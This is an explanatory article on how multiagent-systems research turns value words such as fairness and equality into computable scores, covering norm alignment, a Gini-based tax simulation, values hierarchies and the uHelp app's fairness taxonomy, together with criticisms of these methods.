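# Grounding Value Words in Observable States and Actions

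## What does it mean to ground a value word?

To ground a value word, such as "fairness", "safety" or "privacy", is to write a rule that lets a computer work out, from facts it can access, how far something satisfies the value the word names. The practice belongs mainly to research on multiagent systems, the branch of computer science that studies how programs and people interact in a shared environment. It overlaps with AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people want them to.

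Suppose the organisers of a neighbourhood help scheme want their app to treat members fairly. The instruction "be fair" gives the program nothing to compute. In *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning*, Osman and d'Inverno (2024) give such a scheme a rule: nobody should ask for help more often than they volunteer it. The app can check this by counting requests and offers. They then imagine the same app being used by a group whose volunteers look after older people. The older people ask for help and seldom volunteer, so the original rule would mark most of them as unfair. This group needs "fairness" to mean that the work is divided evenly among the volunteers. Both are ordinary meanings of the word, so the word alone doesn't determine which one the program should apply.

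### States, actions, properties and norms

A program needs a description of the world before it can check anything in it. *Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) uses a standard one, the labelled transition system, and illustrates it with a payday, to which amounts have been added here. A *state* describes the world at one moment, such as a worker having 1,000 euros. An *action* is something an agent does, such as paying the worker's salary of 2,000 euros. The resulting move to a state where the worker has 3,000 euros is a *transition*. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions, such as a year of paydays with rent payments in between. A *norm* is a rule that permits, forbids, rewards or taxes actions, and in this model it changes where transitions lead. Under a 20% income tax, the same payday leads to a state where the worker has 2,600 euros.

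A *property* is a statement about the world that a program can check. "Women and men receive the same salary" is a property, and anyone grounding equality between men and women would probably include it. Sierra and colleagues add equal maternity and paternity leave. Their example of a property that should make no difference to this value is that engineers earn between 40,000 and 50,000 euros. A payroll system could check the engineers' pay about as easily as the pay gap, so being checkable doesn't show that a property belongs to the value. Somebody has to judge that, or an algorithm has to infer it from people's judgements.

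A *grounding* turns such observable features into a score. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a function $A_v$ that gives each thing assessed a real number, higher when the thing promotes the value $v$ more. Listing these functions for all the values in a domain produces the *grounding function*

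$$G_V(e) = (A_{v_1}(e), \dots, A_{v_m}(e)),$$

which gives each thing $e$ one score per value. What $e$ stands for depends on the domain. It can be a trajectory, the outcome of a government policy, or a route for a car trip.

### Meaning, importance and aggregation

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' example of a car trip helps separate a value's grounding from the weight a person gives it, two things that everyday talk about values runs together. A traveller can take a short route through a congested city centre or a slightly slower highway that burns much less fuel. Efficiency is grounded in travel time and sustainability in fuel consumption. Both are scored as negative numbers, so scores closer to zero are better. The last two columns add up the scores for travellers who weight the values differently.

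| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total, efficiency weighted 2 to 1 | Total, efficiency weighted 3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 | −7.4 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 | −7.5 |

The first two columns of scores define the value words here. The weights represent how much each value matters to a particular traveller, and the resulting ranking is that traveller's *value system*. Someone who cares twice as much about efficiency as about the other value should take the highway, even though the city route is more efficient, because the highway's fuel saving outweighs the lost time. Someone who cares three times as much should take the city route, though both travellers mean the same thing by the two words.

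Changing what a value word means has a different effect from changing its weight. If sustainability were grounded in distance driven instead of fuel burned, the short city route would be ahead on both values, and no positive weights could make the highway the preferred route.

The separation is less clean than it looks in the table. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that the result depends on the units of the scores. If the unit of time is halved, the efficiency scores become −3.6 and −4.2, and the traveller with weights of 2 and 1 gets −9.2 for the city and −9.6 for the highway. The preferred route changes from the highway to the city, though nobody has changed their mind about what efficiency is or how the routes compare on it. An earlier paper, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025), defines a grounding by rankings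 alone, that is, by which options are at least as aligned with each value as which others. Rankings are probably the part of a value's meaning that people can state with some confidence. But a weighted sum also needs distances, and "twice as important" has no definite meaning until somebody fixes the scale.

*Aggregation*, in the sense that matters here, is the combining of several people's views. The literature uses the same word for combining several values within one person's judgement, and Sierra and colleagues treat both operations side by side. When a group has to reach one verdict on several values, the order of the two can change the answer. Take a proposed entry system for a block of flats, scored from −1 to 1. Ana gives it 1 for security and −1 for privacy, and Ben gives it the reverse. Let everyone judge an option by its worst score, and let the group average its members. If Ana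 and Ben each reach an overall verdict first, both arrive at −1 and so does the group. If the group first averages the scores on each value, it gets 0 for security and 0 for privacy, and the worst of those is 0. The residents end up either firmly opposed or indifferent, from identical opinions. (Plain averaging at both steps avoids this, as Sierra and colleagues note, but agents need not all combine their values by averaging.)

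People who disagree about a decision may disagree about what a value means or about how important it is, and a method for learning values has to make some assumption about which. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) assumes that people nearly agree on what the values mean, with medicine as its real-world example. It lets the importance of each value vary from group to group, as happens in the World Values Survey. Agreement on meaning is necessary because comparing two people's weights on fairness makes sense only if both are weighing the same thing.

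This is a large assumption for some words. The article with the car trip itself describes fairness as meaning either balanced give and take or an equal share of the workload. If people mean different things by a word but a model has only one grounding for it, part of that difference will tend to show up in the weights. Someone who cares intensely about the kind of fairness the model leaves out may then appear not to care much about fairness.

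### Where the idea comes from

Much of the picture of values behind this work comes from the social psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, written in about 2003 for the European Social Survey, Schwartz (2023) describes values as beliefs, bound up with feeling, about desirable goals. They serve as standards for judging actions, people and events, and each person or culture ranks them by importance. They also apply across situations, so honesty can matter at work, in sport and among strangers, whereas a norm usually concerns a specific action or setting. Schwartz distinguishes values by their central goals. The goal of "power" is status and control over people and resources, and the goal of "security" is safety, harmony and stability. Sierra and colleagues adopt most of this, including the idea that each society has a finite set of basic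 values ranked by importance.

A goal such as harmony is still too abstract for a program to check, and Schwartz had reasons for keeping values abstract. The same text criticises survey questions that tie values to particular circumstances. One widely used set of four questions classifies people as "materialists" or "postmaterialists" by the aims they choose for their country. When researchers replaced "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs", the number of materialists changed substantially, in a direction that depended on whether inflation or unemployment was high at the time. Presumably the new wording had not changed people's deep values. Schwartz also points out that a person who picks free speech as the country's top goal may be tolerant, or may belong to an intolerant fringe group that fears the government.

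Grounding does more or less what Schwartz tells survey designers to avoid. This is partly defensible because a survey is meant to find what stays constant in a person across situations, while a program has to reach a verdict in one domain. Still, if a grounding works in one setting, that is no reason to assume it will work in another, and the help scheme for older people is an example.

The other source is the study of argument, especially legal argument. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, two computer scientists, quote Chaïm Perelman, who came to the subject from jurisprudence. Perelman held that people who oppose each other over a decision are disputing, among other things, "the meaning to be given to values", rather than making an error of logic. Bench-Capon (2003) explains in *Persuasion in Practical Argument* that a judge can rationally justify favouring one side by pointing to the values that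 a decision for that side promotes.

To let software argue in this way, Atkinson and Bench-Capon modelled the world as states and transitions between them. For each value, they labelled each transition with a plus if it promotes the value, a minus if it demotes it, and an equals sign if it does neither. The labels apply to transitions because promotion depends on change. For example, reaching a state with $100 promotes wealth only for someone who had less than $100 before.

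The original scheme marked a transition with a plus sign if it promoted a value, but did not explain why it did. Two agents who disagreed about promotion simply had different diagrams. Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2016) concede in *States, goals and values* that the labels came "without any justification in terms of the change in circumstances". They replace the labels with rules. For example, a rule can state that a transition promotes a value if a certain goal does not hold in the current state but holds in the next. Each agent may accept some rules and reject others, so two agents can now argue about the rule itself instead of only observing that their labels differ.

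Van der Weide, Dignum and colleagues had seen this gap earlier. Their 2009 workshop paper, *Practical reasoning using values. Giving meaning to values*, treats a value as an ordering of outcomes from better to worse, and people can argue about what the ordering should depend on. *Arguing About Preferences And Decisions*, a follow-up by van der Weide and colleagues, describes two agents buying a house who both want it to be fun. For one, fun depends on how central the neighbourhood is, while for the other it depends on being close to nature. A program that recorded only "values fun: yes" for both would recommend the same area to both, which would be wrong for one of them.

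Osman (2025) finds in *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems* that AI research still usually specifies values by names such as "fairness", without formally defining them.

### How this differs from the symbol grounding problem

Cognitive science has an older and more ambitious use of the word "grounding". Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how a symbol inside a machine could mean something to the machine itself. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese would find that every entry leads only to more characters, never to anything in the world. Harnad argued that a program which manipulates symbols purely by their shape is in the same position, and that any meaning its symbols have is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He proposed building meaning up from the senses. To identify a horse, a system would need internal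 copies of the shapes that horses cast on the retina, and also learned detectors for the features that reliably separate horses from things it could confuse with them. The word "horse" would then name whatever those detectors pick out.

Grounding a value word is not an attempt to ground a symbol in Harnad's sense. The rule for the help scheme connects "fairness" to two counters, which stand for requests and offers because a programmer set them up that way and members use the app accordingly. By Harnad's standard, the rule is one more dictionary entry, even though it defines fairness by things that can be counted. The app does not need to understand fairness, since the organisers only want it to apply their rule.

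But this dependence on people means that neither counter changes if two members arrange a favour over the phone. The database may then show a fair month even though one member did most of the giving.

### Who chooses, which rival, and how good a stand-in

Someone has to pick the rule. In the help scheme, the app's designers or the members could pick it, or the organisers could use an algorithm trained on members' judgements, though someone would still have to decide whose judgements to collect. Whoever picks the rule decides what "fair" will mean for everyone who uses the app, including people who would have chosen a different rule.

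Rival groundings are common even for narrow, numerical subjects, and they complicate the choice. For income inequality, Osman lists the Gini index, the Palma ratio and the Theil index, and says there are many more. Which of two countries counts as more unequal can depend on the formula used. A designer can choose one formula, combine several, or decide that the word covers several different values.

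Another question is whether the score is the value or only a *proxy*, a measured quantity that stands in for what people care about and can differ from it. The unrecorded favour makes the two differ by accident. A member can also make them differ on purpose, by posting offers of help at hours when nobody will take them up. This is a small case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people aim at it.

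## How can a formula over world states say what a value means?

Someone who values equality between men and women would rather have a world where both earn the same than one where women earn less. Sierra and colleagues turn this observation round and let the preference define the value. They write

$$\mathrm{Prf}^{\alpha}_{v}(s, s') \in [-1, 1]$$

for how much an agent $\alpha$ prefers state $s'$ to state $s$ as far as the value $v$ is concerned. A positive number means that $s'$ is better, a negative number that it is worse, and zero that the two are equally good. The agent appears in the notation because people can share a value word and still rank states differently. (When Sierra and colleagues try the model on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, they give "equality" four different formulas.) The approach is *consequentialist*, which means that it judges actions and rules by the states they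 lead to, whereas some other researchers in the field score the actions themselves.

The preference may depend only on facts that bear on the value:

$$\mathrm{Prf}_v(s, s') = f\big(P(s \models \Phi_v),\; P(s' \models \Phi_v)\big)$$

Here $\Phi_v$ is the set of properties relevant to $v$, such as equal pay and equal parental leave. $P(s \models \Phi_v)$ is the degree to which state $s$ satisfies them, and $f$ turns the degrees for the two states into a preference. Changes in other properties don't affect this preference.

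Sierra and colleagues leave both $P$ and $f$ to future work, and much of what people disagree about in equality would have to be settled in defining them. Suppose a firm closes its pay gap and cuts paternity leave in the same year. Whether that is progress depends on how $P$ combines the two properties. Even with pay alone, somebody has to decide whether narrowing a gap from 20% to 10% counts half as much as closing it, or hardly at all because the pay is still unequal. The equation restricts what a value can depend on, but a designer still has to write the grounding.

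### Equality as a Gini index

Montes and Sierra (2021), in *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, write one out in full. Their setting is a society whose states record how much wealth everyone has, so they take equality to mean economic equality and measure it with the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. For $n$ people with wealth $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and average wealth $\bar{x}$,

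$$GI(s) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} |x_i - x_j|}{2\,n^2\,\bar{x}}, \qquad f_{eq}(s) = 1 - 2\,GI(s).$$

The index is half the average wealth gap between two people, divided by the average wealth. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person in a large population has everything. The second formula rescales and reverses the index, so perfect equality scores 1 and extreme inequality scores close to −1.

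If three people have wealth of 2, 4 and 6, the gaps between them are 2, 2 and 4, which total 8. The formula counts each pair in both directions, so the numerator is 16. The denominator is 2 × 9 × 4 = 72, and the index is 16/72, or 0.222. Suppose a tax office then takes half of everyone's wealth and pays the money back in equal shares. The tax leaves them with 1, 2 and 3 and raises 6, so each person gets 2 back and they end up with 3, 4 and 5. The gaps are now 1, 1 and 2, so the numerator is 8. The denominator is still 72 because the average is still 4. The index falls to 0.111, and the equality score rises from 0.556 to 0.778.

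If one of the three people had everything, the index would be only 2/3, so for three people the score can't fall below −1/3. *The AI Economist* (2020), which describes another tax simulation, corrects for this by multiplying the index by $N/(N-1)$, where $N$ is the number of people, before subtracting it from 1. With 200 people the correction is negligible. The zero point is more arbitrary than the ends of the scale. A society with an index of 0.5 counts as neutral towards equality only because 0.5 is halfway along the scale.

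### Scoring a norm

Legislators usually want to know whether a rule promotes a value, and determining this takes another step. *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (2026) models norms as conditions to be fulfilled and values as objectives to be pursued, and notes that a norm may fail to promote the value it was meant to serve. For example, a landlord either complies with a rent cap or doesn't, but how much the cap promotes equality is a separate question of degree.

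To answer such questions, Sierra and colleagues apply the norm to the world's transitions and then look at the paths the world can take. The degree of alignment of a norm $n$ with a value $v$ is the average preference per transition over those paths. There are usually too many paths to list, so they propose drawing $x$ of them at random, each with $l$ transitions:

$$\mathrm{Algn}^{\alpha}_{n,v} = \frac{1}{x\,l}\sum_{p=1}^{x}\sum_{d=1}^{l}\mathrm{Prf}^{\alpha}_{v}\big(s^{p}_{d-1},\, s^{p}_{d}\big)$$

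where $s^p_d$ is the state that path $p$ reaches after $d$ steps. A positive result means that the norm tends to lead to states the agent prefers. Subtracting the result for one norm from the result for another gives their *relative alignment*.

Suppose the preference for a transition is the amount by which the Gini index falls. On one sampled path, the three people go from (2, 4, 6) to (3, 4, 5) and then to (4, 4, 4), which gives preferences of 0.111 and 0.111. On another, they go from (2, 4, 6) to (3, 4, 5) and back, which gives 0.111 and −0.111. The alignment is the average over the four transitions, 0.222 / 4 = 0.056.

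The middle state cancelled out on each path. Whenever the preference is a difference between two scores, the sum along a path depends only on where the path starts and ends. A norm that makes wealth swing for ten years and a norm that steadily narrows the gaps therefore get the same alignment if their paths share a starting state and a final state. Sierra and colleagues mention that someone might prefer a steady increase, and that the distant future might deserve more weight, but leave such variants for later.

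Their definition also allows preferences that don't come from any score. An agent could prefer state B to A, C to B and A to C, each by 0.5. A norm that moved society from A to B to C and back to A forever would have an alignment of 0.5, even though the world would return to its starting state every three steps.

The formula gives every transition the same weight, as if all were equally likely. Sierra and colleagues say that this is false in reality, because norms make some states likelier than others and people don't choose at random. This simplification is awkward for norms such as a parking fine, which works mainly by getting people to park elsewhere. Under equal weights, people who park illegally lose money but keep doing it as often as before. The fine's score therefore omits its effect on behaviour, which is presumably why a town would introduce it. Weighting transitions by their probabilities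 would solve this and would be easy to add to the formula, but somebody would first need a model of how people respond to the norm.

### The tax society

Sierra and colleagues end by asking which set of norms would have the best alignment. Montes and Sierra study this question using a simulation. They focus on norms because the operator of a shared platform can set its rules, but can't build values into the software agents that use it when other people wrote them, as is often the case.

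The simulated society has 200 agents, each starting with a random wealth between 0 and 100. In each round the program ranks them by wealth, divides them into five groups of 40 and taxes each group at its own rate. The money goes into a common fund, which grows by 5% and then returns to the agents, with a set share for each group. Ten of the agents always try to evade the tax. The authorities catch an evader with a probability of at most one half, and then collect the tax plus a fine. A tax code consists of twelve numbers: five tax rates, five shares, the chance of catching an evader and the size of the fine.

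Besides equality, the tax code should promote fairness, which here means that evaders end up poor:

$$f_{fair}(s) = 2\,\hat{P}(\text{agent } i \text{ is in the poorest group} \mid i \text{ is an evader}) - 1$$

The score is 1 if all ten evaders are in the poorest group and −1 if none of them is.

The alignment of a tax code $N$ is the score that the final state can be expected to have,

$$\mathrm{Algn}_{N,v} = \mathbb{E}\big[f_v(\text{final state under } N)\big],$$

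which they estimate from 500 runs of ten rounds each. This differs from the earlier formula in two respects. Ignoring the states along the way matters little, since they would mostly have cancelled out anyway. Montes and Sierra consider the other difference more significant. Neither score is any agent's own preference. Both belong to an outside examiner, such as a tax authority, who can see everyone's wealth and judges the society by standards of its own.

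A genetic algorithm searches for tax codes that align well with the chosen values. It keeps a population of 100 codes, combines the numbers from those that score well to produce new ones, and repeats. Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, report four searches. Two each maximise alignment with a single value. The third maximises the product of the two alignment scores, corrected so that two negative scores don't make a positive one, and the fourth maximises the lower of the two scores.

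| Search target | Tax rates, poorest to richest group (%) | Shares of the fund, poorest to richest group (%) | Chance of catching an evader | Fine | Equality | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no taxes) | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 0% | 0% | 0.34 | −0.59 |
| Equality | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27 | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13 | 44% | 61% | 0.95 | −0.28 |
| Fairness | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66 | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9 | 45% | 56% | 0.60 | 0.93 |
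| Product of the two | 2, 79, 56, 65, 59 | 2, 28, 25, 35, 10 | 31% | 77% | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Lower of the two | 4, 60, 74, 33, 58 | 3, 37, 35, 16, 9 | 45% | 85% | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The first row is the baseline for the others. Wealth distributed uniformly between 0 and 100 has a Gini index of about a third, so this society scores 0.34 for equality before any tax. A tax code's gain over the first row is therefore a better measure of its effect than whether its score is positive. The equality score rises by 0.61 as the Gini index falls to about 0.025.

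The algorithm's tax code for equality is reassuringly close to one that can be worked out on paper. If everybody pays 27% and gets back an equal share of the revenue, each round shrinks the gap between any two taxpayers to 73% of what it was, and only about 4% of it is left after ten rounds.

The fairness code relies mainly on redistribution rather than harsher punishment. Every round, it takes about 70% of the wealth of the top two groups, where uncaught evaders tend to be, and pays the largest share of the fund to the middle group, most of whom are honest. Its fine is lower than the equality code's, and its chance of catching evaders is about the same. The poorest group pays and receives almost nothing, so an evader who lands there stays there, and about 96% of evaders end up there. But this group always has 40 members and there are only ten evaders, so it also includes at least 30 honest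 taxpayers. The whole group shares 2% of the fund, and the fairness formula doesn't refer to its honest members.

Montes and Sierra use the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing credit among the members of a team, to measure how much each norm contributes to alignment. For each of the four norms (tax rates, shares, detection and fine), they average how much the alignment rises when that norm is added, over every order in which the norms could be switched on. For fairness, the rule for sharing out the fund gets 0.45, about as much as detection and fines get, though the sharing rule affects everyone and detection and fines affect only evaders.

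For equality, the tax rates are credited with 0.50 of the total gain of 0.61, and the sharing rule with only 0.03. Montes and Sierra infer, probably mistakenly, that the wealth distribution narrows as soon as the taxes are collected. In the example with three people, the tax alone changed (2, 4, 6) into (1, 2, 3), which has the same Gini index, and the whole improvement came from paying the money back. The tax code in the table behaves in much the same way. For five people who own 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, collecting the taxes lowers the index only from 0.320 to 0.315, and sharing out the fund then lowers it to 0.208. The sharing rule gets little credit because "switching it off" means replacing it with five equal shares, which is close to what the equality code does anyway.

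Montes and Sierra call these tax codes "optimal", which is also a little generous. The search stops once it finds a code that scores above 0.9, so the equality and fairness codes are good, but others may be better. There is little reason to read meaning into details such as the fourth group paying 35% while the richest pays 27%.

A larger limitation is that the agents in this society never change their behaviour. Evaders always try to evade, everyone else always pays, and nobody works for their money. Wealth grows only while it is in the common fund, so a tax of 72% makes the society richer. In *The AI Economist*, agents earn their income by working and learn to adapt when tax rates change, and the main objective of the tax policy is equality multiplied by productivity. Montes and Sierra expect their results to change with the mix of agents and how those agents reason. A tax code that fits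 today's population also might not fit next year's. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* that the fit between a system's norms and its members' values is never permanent, because members come and go and both values and norms change.

Later work has extended the method. Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023), in *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System*, object that earlier research aligned norms with one value at a time and treated agents as all alike. They use evolutionary algorithms that optimize for several objectives at once. Osman describes a simulation closer to real policy. Experts first sorted policies by whether they discriminate against the poor, and in the simulation the discriminatory ones led to more inequality.

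### What the scores leave out

Under the equality code, most evaders become the richest people in the society because they keep whatever they aren't caught withholding and still collect their share of the fund. The equality score is still 0.95, because ten rich people among 200 barely affect the Gini index when everyone else has almost the same amount. Montes and Sierra say that this outcome "clearly goes against our sense of what a fair tax code should produce", and add that their fairness formula doesn't fully capture the problem either. That formula counts only the evaders in the poorest group, so an evader in the second-poorest group lowers the score as much as one who has become the richest person in the society.

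The Gini index also doesn't depend on who has what. If the person with 2 and the person with 6 swap their wealth, it stays at 0.222. It doesn't depend on how the wealth changed hands either. A tax turned (2, 4, 6) into (3, 4, 5) above, but the score would have risen by the same amount if the richest person had given 1 to the poorest, or if the poorest had stolen it.

Nozick (1974), in *Distributive Justice*, makes this criticism of what he calls "current time-slice" principles of justice, which judge a distribution by its structure at one moment. He holds that "justice in holdings is historical; it depends upon what actually has happened." In his best-known example, everyone starts with whatever distribution the reader thinks is just. A million people then each pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up with $250,000. If the starting point was equal shares,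 the equality score has gone down, even though people only bought tickets. Nozick adds that looking at a sequence of distributions instead of a single one doesn't help. So the same objection applies to the average that Sierra and colleagues compute over a whole path, if its states record only what people own.

How much this matters depends on the value word. Nozick's argument is about justice. A designer who grounds "equality" in the Gini index can reasonably reply that people did become less equal when Chamberlain got rich, and that whether he deserved the money concerns a different value. A designer who used the same formula for "fairness" or "justice" couldn't give that reply. A designer can also put some history into the state. Montes and Sierra do this to a small extent, since their fairness score depends on which agents are evaders.

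The Gini index also omits some aspects of equality itself. It measures gaps relative to the average, so two people with 10 and 20 get the same score as two people with 1,000 and 2,000. *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* compares two situations with these levels. Many people would think the second better overall, but its inequality is hard to deny and seems worse, because the gap is a hundred times as large.

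The equality score also doesn't capture the shape of the wealth distribution. The last tax code in the table splits the society into two classes, one above 50 units of wealth and one below, with all the evaders in the lower class. This code scores higher on equality than the one that maximises the product of the two values, though many people would hesitate to call a two-class society the more equal one.

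A score for equality alone can also improve when nobody gains. If three people with 3, 4 and 5 drop to 1 each, their score rises from 0.778 to 1. Philosophers call this the levelling down objection. *Another Defence of the Priority View* treats it as forceful but not decisive, since it isn't absurd to hold that such a change makes things better in one way. The problem never arises in the tax society, because the fund always pays out more than it took in. In other settings, multiplying equality by productivity, as *The AI Economist* does, guards against it.

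Some egalitarians would say that wealth is the wrong thing to measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) distinguishes people who want everyone to have an equal share of some good from people who want everyone to relate as equals, without hierarchy or exploitation. The 200 agents have no such relations. Their states record only an amount of wealth and a wealth group, so no formula over these could show whether one agent has power over another.

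## How do value taxonomies link an abstract word to a checkable property?

The tax simulation moves from the word "equality" to the Gini index in one step. Someone who thinks equality is about power can reject the formula, but can't point to an intermediate step they disagree with, because there are none. A *value taxonomy* supplies intermediate steps. It starts from a value word, lists narrower ideas beneath it, and ends in properties that a program can check.

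### Values, norms and design requirements

Engineering ethics has a similar tool, the *values hierarchy*. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, describes its three levels. Values are at the top, and design requirements, which are specific enough for an engineer to build to, are at the bottom. Between them are norms, which express what it means to pursue the value in a given setting. (These norms are aims for a product, unlike the tax codes above, which are rules for agents.)

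One of his examples is housing for hens, which the Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018) recounts from a lecture. The value is animal welfare, and two of the norms are that hens should have enough living space and nests for laying. "Enough living space" then becomes at least 450 cm² of floor per hen and a height of 40 cm over at least 65% of the area, both of which an inspector can check with a tape measure.

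The phrase "enough living space" does not determine how much space a hen should have. European law once used a figure of 450 cm² per hen, less than three quarters of a sheet of A4 paper. EU Monitor's *Richtlijn 1999/74*, a summary of the later rules, gives a minimum of 550 cm² from 2003 for basic cages. Where hens can move around freely, it gives a limit of nine hens per square metre, or about 1,100 cm² each. The value and the norm are the same in all these cases. Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020), in *Designing for Human Rights in AI*, make the general point that the lower levels cannot be deduced from the higher ones, so people can accept a value and still dispute any step below it.

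Designers can also read a hierarchy upwards by asking what each requirement is for. Van de Poel's lecture slides, also called *Design for values*, do this for biofuels. The requirement that the crop be inedible serves sustainability indirectly. An inedible crop helps to avoid a rise in food prices, avoiding that rise is a matter of justice between people alive today, and the slides treat this justice as part of sustainability.

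Aizenberg and van den Hoven list four relations that "for the sake of" can cover: the lower item can be a means to the higher one, a goal that contributes to it, something that makes it possible without contributing directly, or the removal of an obstacle to it. An inedible crop probably belongs in the last group, because it removes one cause of expensive food without making anyone's situation more just. A program that only adds up satisfied requirements would miss this distinction by counting the removal of an obstacle as an achievement.

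Van de Poel judges a specification mainly by whether meeting its requirements counts as an instance of respecting the value. When he proposed the hierarchy in 2013, he also wanted each norm to be an appropriate and sufficient response to the value, and each requirement to be more specific than its norm about where it applies, what it aims at and what to do. In the biofuel example, requiring an inedible crop is not sufficient, because farmers could grow it on land that used to produce wheat and food prices would still rise. The hierarchy therefore has a second requirement that the crop should not compete for farmland.

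The hens are a harder case for the main test because even if a cage passed every measurement, many people would deny that keeping a hen in it respects her welfare. Someone at the lecture asked whether a designer who cares about animal welfare should design battery cages at all. Van de Poel agreed that the question matters morally but said that his approach doesn't cover it, according to the Delft Design for Values Institute. A program can check a cage against the requirements, but checking the requirements against the value takes a person who already has some idea of what welfare is.

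The institute also objects that the hierarchy leaves out a level. Before deciding how much space welfare requires, a designer has to decide what welfare is. It could mean meeting the needs hens have in natural conditions, or it could depend on how hens feel, which researchers might measure through stress. Van de Poel does discuss this step, which he calls *conceptualisation*. It clarifies what a value means in general, while *specification* translates the value into norms and requirements for one setting.

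His example of conceptualisation is privacy in a health app. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little personal data as possible and delete it after a while. If it means control, the app can collect more, but it needs a screen where users decide who sees what and a database that records their decisions. If it means that information goes only where people would find it fitting, for instance to their doctor but not to their employer, the designers have to establish those expectations and build them into the app. A team that went straight from "privacy" to a list of requirements would choose one of these meanings, perhaps without noticing.

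### A graph with properties at the bottom

A values hierarchy is mainly an aid to discussion. Osman and d'Inverno define a similar structure that software can store and compute with:

$$V = (N, E, I).$$

$N$ is a set of nodes, each of which is either a label, such as "fairness" or "reciprocity", or a property. $E$ is a set of edges, each running from a more general node to a more specific one. $I$ gives each node a number for its importance or leaves it undefined.

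The result is a *directed acyclic graph*, meaning that every edge has a direction and following the edges never leads back to the starting point. A node can have parents in different branches, which a tree would not allow. For example, "equal treatment" can come under both "social justice" and "equality".

Properties can appear only at the ends of branches. Osman and d'Inverno find it paradoxical for a concrete property to be more general than an abstract idea. A property could sensibly sit above another property that it covers, but they rule this out for simplicity. The software would otherwise have to verify that the first covers the second, and somebody would have to decide whether a property's depth affects its weight. A label can also end a branch, but with no property under it, the software cannot assess that part of the value.

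In their examples, importance runs from −1, for something people oppose, to 1. The importance of a parent has to be the average of its children's:

$$I(n) = \frac{1}{|X_n|}\sum_{c \in X_n} I(c),$$

where $X_n$ is the set of children of node $n$. The argument for averaging starts from three conditions. The order of the children should make no difference. If all the children are equally important, the parent should be exactly as important as they are. And making a child more important should never make the parent less so. It follows that a parent's importance always lies between those of its least and most important children, which leads Osman and d'Inverno to some kind of average. They choose the simple one.

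The second condition may not hold. Someone might care moderately about each of several aspects of fairness but a great deal about fairness as a whole, and an average can't be higher than all the values that go into it.

Since people rarely want to rate every node, an algorithm calculates the missing ratings. If a parent has an importance of 0.6 and one of its two children has 0.8, the other child must have 0.4. If the parent has 0.9 and the first child 0.2, the same calculation gives the second child 1.6, which is outside the scale. The printed algorithm doesn't check for this, though it does report an error when people rate a parent and all its children and the ratings are inconsistent.

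### Fairness in uHelp

The help scheme in which nobody should ask for more than they volunteer comes from a real app, uHelp. A team including Osman developed it at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in Barcelona. People use it to find help among their contacts, such as someone to cover for them at work tomorrow or lend them chairs for a party. Fairness emerged as an important value in the team's design meetings with potential users.

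The team talked to an association of single parents in Barcelona, which wanted to stop members from constantly asking for help and never offering it. For them, fairness meant balanced give and take. A community for older people, which came later, instead wanted the work divided evenly among its volunteers.

The taxonomy that Osman and d'Inverno draw for the app has room for both:

- Fairness
  - Reciprocity
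    - Balanced give and take
      - $p_1$: compares a member's requests with their offers of help
      - $p_2$: compares a member's requests with the times they were chosen to help
  - Fair treatment
    - Balanced division of labour
      - $p_3$: the volunteers' shares of the tasks are close to equal
    - Fitting reward (no property yet)

"Fitting reward", the idea that demanding tasks should earn more, was added to make the illustration richer. No uHelp community had asked for it, so it is not linked to a checkable property.

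The two properties under "balanced give and take" illustrate how a grounding might improve with experience. Osman and d'Inverno imagine that the app starts with $p_2$, which gives members credit only for help that somebody accepted. Some members volunteer repeatedly but are never chosen, so the app counts them as taking without giving and stops them from asking for help. The designers then add $p_1$, which counts offers whether or not anyone accepts them. This is fairer to the unchosen volunteers, but easier to game with empty offers.

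A community adapts the general taxonomy by setting its own importance numbers. The community for older people gives $p_1$ and $p_2$ an importance of 0 and $p_3$ 0.9. The app then hides the branches that lead only to properties with an importance of 0, leaving a single line from "fairness" to an even division of work.

Importance represents both whether a property is part of what a community means by fairness and how much the community cares about it. Here, a zero for $p_1$ means that the community doesn't count balanced give and take as part of fairness, but people who do count it and don't care about it could produce the same zero. Averaging treats both cases the same way. Osman and d'Inverno say that the upper nodes inherit the 0.9 from $p_3$, which makes fairness very important to this community. But their printed procedure averages over the whole graph before it hides anything, so reciprocity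 gets 0, fair treatment gets 0.9, and fairness gets 0.45. The community would seem only half as committed to fairness because it rejected a meaning that other people had given the word.

### From leaves to a score

To score a community's behaviour, the software multiplies how well the behaviour satisfies each property by how important the property is, adds up the results and divides by the number of properties:

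$$A = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} I(p_i)\, sd(p_i),$$

where $k$ is the number of properties in use and $sd(p_i)$ is the degree of satisfaction of property $p_i$.

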